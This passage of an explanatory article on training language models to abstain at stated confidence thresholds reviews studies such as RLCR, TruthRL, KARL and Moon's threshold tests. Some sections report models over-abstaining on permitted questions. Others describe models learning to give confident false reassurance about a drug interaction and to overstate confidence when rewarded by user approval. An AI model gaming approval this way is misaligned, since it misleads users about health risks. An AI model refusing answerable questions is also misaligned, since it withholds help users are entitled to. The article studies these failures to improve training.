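| Maths: none | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

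Most of the improvement came from the reward. Merely telling the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34.

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the researchers' department, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That holds for HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar tasks the error fell by only about half, leaving an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. If the model gives 80% confidence when the true figure is 59%, it passes a 75% threshold, and at the values used for the herbal remedy its answer does harm on average.

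### Rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know"

Other researchers have trained models to abstain outright, with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with access to retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining earns $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above $(1+r)/2$. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the total value of 100 responses to a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 from a wrong one.

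| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | −58.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that a reward of 0 works best and that 0.5 encourages too much abstention. But they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which assumes a 50% threshold. For someone with a 75% threshold, the more cautious model is better, and it is the only one of the four that beats a model that never answers.

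In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the same reward can affect two models very differently. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of questions and Qwen on 16%. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on 100% and Qwen on 41%.

Granite's abstention may have been a sensible response to its reward. Before training, it answered about 47% of the questions correctly. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, answering gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above 65%. A model with Granite's accuracy therefore does best by always abstaining, unless it can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

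The method failed to teach abstention on open-ended maths problems. Granite was allowed to answer "I don't know", but before training it did so in only 0.03% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes tries. With eight attempts per problem, an abstention would appear on about one problem in 400. After training, the model never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%.

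Jha and colleagues then taught Granite to abstain before the reinforcement learning by replacing a random 30% of the correct answers in its training data with "I don't know". This version abstained on 39% of the maths problems, but it was right on only 57% of those it answered, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained. It had not learned when to say "I don't know". The test had only about 100 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

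The method can work on open-ended questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained the newer Qwen3.5-4B on hard maths problems, after a short warm-up that taught it the answer format. Raising the penalty for an error from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. With a penalty of 1, the model gave 87.6% right answers and 6.25% wrong ones. For a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 3 from an error, that model is worth about 69 per 100 problems, while the models trained with penalties of 0 and 10 are each worth about 54.

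On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 for wrong answers abstained every time. Too high a penalty makes models abstain too often. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" push models towards guessing, much as users' ratings do.

Training can also make models too cautious at moderate penalties. The usual method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, an abstention scores above the average and the model learns to abstain more. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, early in training, such groups outnumber those containing both a right answer and an abstention, so the model may stop answering before it has learned which questions it can answer correctly. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Wei and colleagues' rewards on a set of search-engine questions,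 it abstained on 83% and got 12% right. The same model trained only for correctness got 37% right.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to reward abstention only when every answer in the group is wrong, and to penalise it otherwise. They first train on some questions with a reward for correctness alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised right answers from 34.9% to 42.7% compared with the fixed rewards, but also raised wrong ones from 11.5% to 16.7%. This is a gain for a user with a 50% threshold, but at a 75% threshold, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −3, the value of 100 responses falls from 0.4 to −7.4.

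A reward doesn't fully determine how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore never scores lower than answering, yet the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55% of one set of questions and 28% of another. According to the paper, the easiest way to earn the reward with little change in behaviour is to keep giving confident right answers. The point at which the model stops answering therefore depends partly on how far training moves it from its original behaviour.

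### Do models follow a stated threshold?

If models could follow a threshold stated in the prompt, a company could use one model to answer questions about both drug interactions and pub quizzes. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025, on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains would.

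A simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, raised every model's score when the prompt stated the penalty for errors. On the ordinary version of the test, which states no penalty, the check lowered accuracy.

Mohamadi and colleagues found that penalties had even less effect. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose as many points as 100 right answers would gain, and the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Their questions came from school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, whereas Kalai and colleagues asked about obscure facts, where a model may abstain more readily.

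A prompt's wording can make a model abstain more often without making it follow a threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions with a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

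Moon then told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely changed as the threshold rose.

Moon also trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50%. It should have answered more at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, but it answered only 17%. At 75%, it answered 1%, but adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this above 90%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at an unseen threshold of 75%.

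In October 2026, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried making the reward depend on the stated threshold in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B at three thresholds and tested it at two others. On average, this model scored slightly higher than one trained with a reward that didn't depend on the stated threshold, but the difference varied too much between training runs to be conclusive. Terven and colleagues point out that the training method compares responses within a group, so if every response is an answer, changing the threshold shifts all the scores equally and the model learns nothing from the change.

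Training a separate selector to estimate whether each of the model's answers was right, without changing the model itself, gave clearer results. The system shows an answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Compared with a filter based on the model's judgement of its answers, the selector let the system answer 31% of trivia questions instead of 20%, and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23% to 14.5%. Ordinary software compares the estimate with the threshold, so raising the threshold can't make the system answer more questions. But when Terven and colleagues applied the same selector to a different set of questions, the system scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

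### Calibrated to approval

All of these methods require knowing whether the answer was right. The researchers had reference answers, but a company that trains on behavioural feedback has only users' reactions. Damani and colleagues' proof applies to any yes-or-no signal, so if $c$ is 1 when the user approves of an answer, the same reward trains the model to output the probability that the user will approve.

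Suppose users approve of all right answers and 80% of wrong ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an approval probability of

$$0.30\times1+0.70\times0.80=0.86.$$

The answer passes a 75% threshold, although with the values used for the herbal remedy it leaves the user worse off by 1.8 on average. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong has an 80% chance of approval, so the model never abstains.

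The usual calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem if the company also measured success by approval. If users approve 86% of the answers to which the model assigns 86% confidence, the measured calibration error is zero.

The company could raise the threshold for approval to 95%. If users approve of 80% of wrong answers, an answer then needs a 75% chance of being right to meet the threshold. But if they approve of 90% of wrong answers about herbs, an answer about herbs needs only a 50% chance. The right threshold again depends on how often users miss errors, which the company doesn't know.

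Approval also affects which answer the model gives. Suppose again that 95% of users accept the false reassurance about St John's wort and 90% accept the correct warning. If the model's stated confidence matches these approval rates, RLCR's reward averages 0.90 for the reassurance and 0.81 for the warning. The model therefore learns to tell the user, with 95% stated confidence, that the combination is safe.

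A model may not even report its predictions of approval honestly. The proof assumes that the stated confidence doesn't affect the signal, which is true when a program checks the answer. But users see the stated confidence, and in several experiments people found confident advice more credible when they couldn't check it. A model could therefore score higher by overstating its confidence.

### Where the labels can come from

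Programs can check some answers by running code or comparing a number with the solution to a maths problem. Simple checks often reject right answers written in an unexpected form, which produces the opposite bias to approval. If a program accepts 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, an answer that is 90% likely to be right has only a 63% chance of passing, so a model trained with a 75% threshold will withhold it.

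Marking correct answers wrong can ruin the training. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, their model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Terven and colleagues required an exact match with a listed answer, then reviewed 150 of the graded responses. Forty of those marked wrong were actually right, while all 64 marked right were right. They had not chosen the responses to be representative, so the review doesn't give the overall error rate.

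AI judges can be much better than exact matching when they have a reference answer. Moon's judge agreed with the final human-reviewed labels on 97% of a random sample of 240 replies. But most users' questions don't come with a reference answer.

Experts can supply labels where programs can't, and setting a threshold may not take many labels. In one of Moon's tests, a filter set at 75% did worse than always abstaining when Moon calibrated it on 100 labelled answers, but better with 200. Using all 2,540 available labels improved it only a little more. A pharmacist who took ten minutes per answer would need about 33 hours to label 200.

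Those labels might not work for other topics. When Moon calibrated a filter on general trivia and applied it to questions that included many on obscure subjects, the filter scored lower than always abstaining at a 75% threshold. A company would probably need separate labels for herbal remedies and children's medicines.

Long answers need more detailed labels because one paragraph can mix true and false claims. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* splits a model's responses into single facts or steps and uses known answers to find the wrong ones. It then trains the model on versions of the responses that leave out the wrong pieces or stop at "Unsure from Here". The user gets the reliable part of an answer, but the training requires someone to be able to check each piece.

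Later outcomes are useful labels when they show whether the answer was right, as when a predicted event does or doesn't happen, but many outcomes of advice don't show this. Suppose 2% of users have a bad outcome after a false reassurance and 1% after a correct warning. If the company counts every answer without a bad outcome as right, the false reassurance appears 98% reliable and passes a 75% threshold.

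### Refusals need a different standard

Accuracy labels don't help with justified refusals. An accurate recipe for poison scores 1 under the threshold score and a refusal scores 0, whatever the threshold. A higher penalty for errors discourages only inaccurate recipes. RLCR would also reward the model for giving an accurate recipe with high confidence.

A company therefore needs a written standard for which requests the model should decline, and graders who judge whether each response meets it. It can then score each response on the standard and on accuracy, and either reward the two scores separately or multiply them, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety. The standard must also count needless refusals as failures, or the model can meet it by refusing everything.

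A proper scoring rule can still help with borderline requests. The model could output the probability that an answer would break the standard, and the graders' verdicts would supply $c$. The model would then be calibrated to those verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If graders overlook dangerous details in a chemistry answer because they don't know the subject, the model will learn to assign such answers a low probability of breaking the standard, so the company needs graders who can recognise the danger.
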